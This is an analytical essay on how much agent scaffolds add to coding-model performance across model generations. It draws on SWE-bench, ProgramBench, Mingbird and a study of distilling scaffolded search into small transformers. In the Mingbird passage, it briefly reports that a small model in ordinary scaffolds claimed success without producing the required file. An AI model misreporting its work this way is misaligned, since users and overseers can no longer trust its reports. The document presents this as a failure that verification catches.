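A stronger model might manage its own work well enough that extra scaffolding adds little. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects published SWE-bench Verified results in which the same model ran in both mini-SWE-agent and a fuller scaffold. Compared with mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 for its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. SWE-agent added 9.6 points for the older model and 4.1 for the newer one. OpenHands also raised the odds of success by less for the newer model, multiplying them by 1.3 rather than 1.8, so the scale's upper limit does not explain the decline.

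Hu and colleagues then ran their own comparison of mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Among five Qwen models, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points for the weakest to 2.7 for the strongest, a difference of ten tasks that could easily be due to chance. Its advantage showed no steady trend among five DeepSeek models. OpenCode did little for DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle models more, and barely helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved 34.3% of the tasks with it and 33.7% without. Hu and colleagues suggest that the weakest model could not use OpenCode's extra tools and the strongest did not need them.

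The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a whole program by studying how the original behaves. Only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode. On the full set of 200 tasks, it raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 43% to 52% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45% to 52%. Bug fixing follows a familiar routine, and developers have probably trained their models heavily on it. Rebuilding a program requires more decisions, so a strong model has more use for tools that organise the work.

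Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find the source of the gain. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files added 3.5 to 4.6 points. Helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's output with the original's, added 4.5 to 5.9. General-purpose helpers made results worse. Compressing the context cut the input by more than half but lowered the score by 4 to 5 points, probably because it removed requirements that the agent still needed. All the parts together added 6 to 7 points, less than the sum of the useful parts' individual gains.

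In one task, the agent running in mini-SWE-agent tried 133 small experiments on the original program and passed 25% of the tests. With the fuller scaffold, it tried 43 and passed 68%. In another task, the fuller scaffold raised the number of experiments from 3 to 45 and the share of tests passed from 62% to 75%. The fuller scaffold helped by improving the agent's judgment of when it knew enough, which meant fewer experiments in the first task and more in the second.

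A scaffold can determine whether a weak model works at all. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold built for models small enough to run on a laptop. A Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters scored 0.82 out of 1 in it, compared with 0.27 in the best of three ordinary scaffolds. In the ordinary scaffolds, 53 of the model's 54 runs ended within two minutes, although the limit was at least 90 minutes, because the model gave up or reported success without having produced the required file. In Mingbird, a task counts as finished only after a program has checked the files. Switching off most of these checks lowered the score by 0.15 on tasks not used in designing the scaffold, and just telling the model to check did not make up the difference. Wang and Huang ran these tests on their own scaffold, but they published the tasks and the scoring program.

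Across the ten models in Harness-Bench, those with higher average scores tended to show smaller score differences between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76). But even for the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate of complete success varied by 9 points between scaffolds, a difference that averages of partial credit can hide.

Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that the strongest models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder research questions, however, the gap between scaffolds was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, at 28 points, and only 6 points for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes runs disrupted by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. Starace also ran every model without written reasoning, so a scaffold that imposed a planning stage may have done some of the reasoning that the models would normally do themselves. The simplest scaffold also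 had different web tools.

PolyWorkBench is less affected by both problems, and there the gap was 22.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and under 1 for the weaker GLM-5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of the five models. These results contradict a general rule that scaffolds matter less as models improve. They better support the narrower claim that, on familiar programming tasks, strong models now do nearly as well with a command line as with a full product. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of the same 391 bug-fixing tasks in all three scaffolds.

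### A new model against a new scaffold

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands, slightly above the 64.9% that Claude 4 Sonnet scored with mini-SWE-agent. Changing the scaffold therefore helped about as much as changing the model. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 70.4% with OpenHands, so making both changes helped more than making either one, but by less than the sum of their separate gains.

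The table compares three pairs of older and newer models. The second column gives the newer model's gain over the older one, which depends on the scaffold both models use.

| Models and tasks | Gain from the newer model | Scaffold gap, older model | Scaffold gap, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 4 to 12 points | 14 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, PolyWorkBench | 1 to 13 points | 19 | 23 |
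| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash, 45 hard bug fixes | −3 to 18 points | 7 | 14 |

In all three cases, the older model in its best scaffold beat or came close to the newer model in its worst. The gain from the newer model also depended on the scaffold. In OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 8 more of the 45 tasks than its predecessor, but in mini-SWE-agent it solved slightly fewer. The last row is based on few tasks, though, and on 445 easier ones V4.1-Flash did about equally well in every scaffold.

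Scaffolds can compete with the next model generation, but one generation is a small gain compared with three years of model progress. On METR's tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. Nobody has reported a scaffold that closes a gap like that on those tasks.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a single unit for gains from better models and gains from improvements made after a model's main training, such as a new tool or prompting method. The *compute-equivalent gain* of such an improvement is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same rise in performance. If performance without the improvement is f(C), where C is the training compute, and the improvement raises it to P, the gain is the number k for which f(kC) = P.

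That unit made sense when most progress came from larger training runs and each method seemed to help by a fairly stable amount. Neither condition holds now. Reinforcement learning has raised agents' results with little change in pretraining loss, so no single curve gives k. And a scaffold that adds 14 points to one model and 5 to its successor, or helps one model and harms another, has no fixed value in compute. Those estimates are best read as showing how much of their ability early models left unused.

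### Can training replace a scaffold?

If a scaffold works by making a model plan, check and backtrack, training might teach the model to do these things unprompted. Gai, Block and Risteski tested this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (October 2026), using problems small enough to control completely. The *teacher* is a model inside a scaffold, and each of its runs produces a record of proposals, checks and reversals. A *student* model learns to write such records without the scaffold.

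One task was to write 64 brackets of four types so that every opening bracket has a matching closing one in the right order. Another was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid. The base model was a two-layer transformer with about 680,000 parameters.

One of the scaffolds lets the model propose a step and then estimates V, the chance that the model will finish correctly from a given position. Apart from a small minimum, it undoes the step with probability

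1 − V(after the step) / V(before the step)

If a push lowers the chance of solving the puzzle from 60% to 30%, the scaffold undoes the push half the time. A second scaffold used A*, a classical search method that keeps a list of positions and always explores the most promising one next. The model narrowed the search by choosing two moves to consider from each position. With A*, the teacher solved 99% of ordinary puzzles and 98% of a set with longer solutions.

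When Gai and colleagues trained the base model on the records, its accuracy stayed near the original level and did not match its teachers'. Using twenty times as many records, training for longer or changing the format made little difference. Larger student models did better. On Sokoban, the largest ones outperformed the backtracking teacher, and the gap to the A* teacher shrank from 65 points to 13.

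A simpler scaffold was easier to learn. When a checker detects a mistake, this scaffold deletes the last four brackets and the model writes them again. A student model the same size as the original came within 3 points of this teacher on familiar kinds of bracket sequence, but was about 20 points behind on unfamiliar ones. Longer reasoning also helped. On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model that wrote out 19 or 20 steps did as well as the same model in a scaffold, while models trained to write fewer steps did worse.

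### Power or ease of learning

Gai and colleagues attribute the gap to a limit on what the student can represent, because no setting of its parameters would carry out the whole search. Their theorem concerns a network of N points joined by one-way links. The model only has to look up whether a link runs from one given point to another. A scaffold keeps a list of the points reached so far and needs at most N² of these lookups, or a million for 1,000 points, to determine whether any route leads from the start to the goal.

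A student that sees the whole network at once has to work out for itself whether a route exists. This problem is among the hardest in NL, the class of problems a computer can solve by guessing and checking with very little memory. The theorem assumes that NL is not contained in TC⁰, the class that limits what a transformer can solve without written steps. Researchers widely believe this assumption but have not proved it. If it holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for every network, even if it writes a number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

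The proof is sound, but it does not explain the experiments well. The theorem covers only students that write very little, while the students in the experiments wrote out long search records. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can decide whether a route exists if it writes enough steps. Checking nested brackets is within TC⁰, so the theorem gives no reason to expect students to fail at it. Both tasks also had a small fixed size, whereas the theorem is about inputs that grow without limit.

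Two explanations remain. The students may have been too small for these searches, or training may have missed a setting that would have worked. Larger students did better, which fits both explanations, because larger networks are often easier to train as well as more powerful. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle shows that training can miss a simple solution. Gai and colleagues varied the data and training time extensively, which counts against the second explanation, but they trained students only to copy records. Reinforcement learning might do better, because it lets a student find its own method.

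The teachers also had help that the students lacked. In some versions, an outside program checked whether a position could still lead to a solution, or whether a step was correct. A* can solve these puzzles without a model, and the model only shortens the search. Part of the gap therefore comes from the checker and the search program, not from calling the model repeatedly.

One scaffold was tested on competition mathematics using Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off. It asked the model for several solutions, had it combine them in groups, and repeated this until one answer remained. With 85 calls to the model, the scaffold scored 43.6%, compared with about 31% for a single answer. Student models trained on records of this process levelled off near 36%. Raising the number of adjustable parameters in training added only about 2 points, while starting from a 4-billion-parameter model closed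 the gap to the scaffold's score. The larger model was presumably already better at mathematics, so the result is stronger evidence that a larger model can replace the scaffold than that it learned the scaffold's method.

The same scaffold was much less helpful for QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained intensively to write proofs. It produced no clear gain with up to seven calls, and a gain appeared only with a tree of 40 calls. The full record of that tree was more than five times as long as the context available for training.

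These results suggest a way to judge whether a model can learn to do what its scaffold does. A model can learn a short rule, such as retrying after an error, because following it takes little computation and few tokens. A long search needs a larger model or many more written steps, so copying it into the model may take more computation than keeping the scaffold. A model cannot learn to supply a test result or the contents of a file, because these do not exist until something outside the model produces them.

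### The case for substitution

A scaffold can substitute for a better model when the existing model has the knowledge a task requires but fails because of poor control. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had enough knowledge to do most of Mingbird's tasks but stopped before finishing them. With Mingbird, it scored 0.82, close to the scaffold's average of 0.89 across four models of up to 35 billion parameters, so good control made up for most of the difference in size.

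Changing the software is also far cheaper than training a model, and anyone can do it. When a program can check the result or do the exact work, even a much better model may add nothing. A user who needs only one kind of task done, and has a reliable way to check the results, can reasonably spend money on the scaffold and keep a small model.

### The case for complementarity

On open-ended work, better models get more out of the same scaffold. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max took about the same number of steps in OpenCode, but the newer model made 72 tool calls per task, compared with 40 for the older one. A capable model can use tools to gather more evidence, while a weak model may waste them. That would explain why only the newest models gained on ProgramBench. It would also explain why Claude Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessor by 13 points in Claude Code but by less than 1 point in the Hermes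 scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues expect this to last because a model sees only what the scaffold puts in its context, so even a very able model cannot respond to an error the scaffold doesn't report. They go too far in concluding that better models will not reduce the need for scaffolding, since GPT-6 Astra made up for Pi's missing time limit by setting its own. But the time limit worked only because the scaffold passed the resulting error back to the model.

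### The case for absorption

Developers already train models to do things that scaffolds once had to make them do. Guo and colleagues describe how models learn to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors by practicing in interactive environments, so that the scaffold no longer has to supply these abilities. Li, Zhou and colleagues examined 192 signs of failure in runs on Terminal-Bench 4, and the model began responding to 180 of them without a prompt from the scaffold. openJiuwen's instruction to check every requirement before finishing did not determine the outcome in any of the pairs of runs they compared.

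Added scaffolding also seems to help less than it used to on programming tasks. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, which found that a fixed model's performance did not improve significantly while token use nearly doubled. Training can also correct a poor fit between model and scaffold. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite Polar, a system that used reinforcement learning to train one Qwen model inside several scaffolds. The model gained 22.6 points in Codex and 0.6 in Qwen Code, its own scaffold.

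On this view, the scaffold shrinks to a loop, a command line, storage, time limits and whatever checks the task allows. GPT-6 Astra got its best result on Terminal-Bench 4 with Pi, a scaffold that gives the model four tools, three to read, write and edit files and one to run commands.
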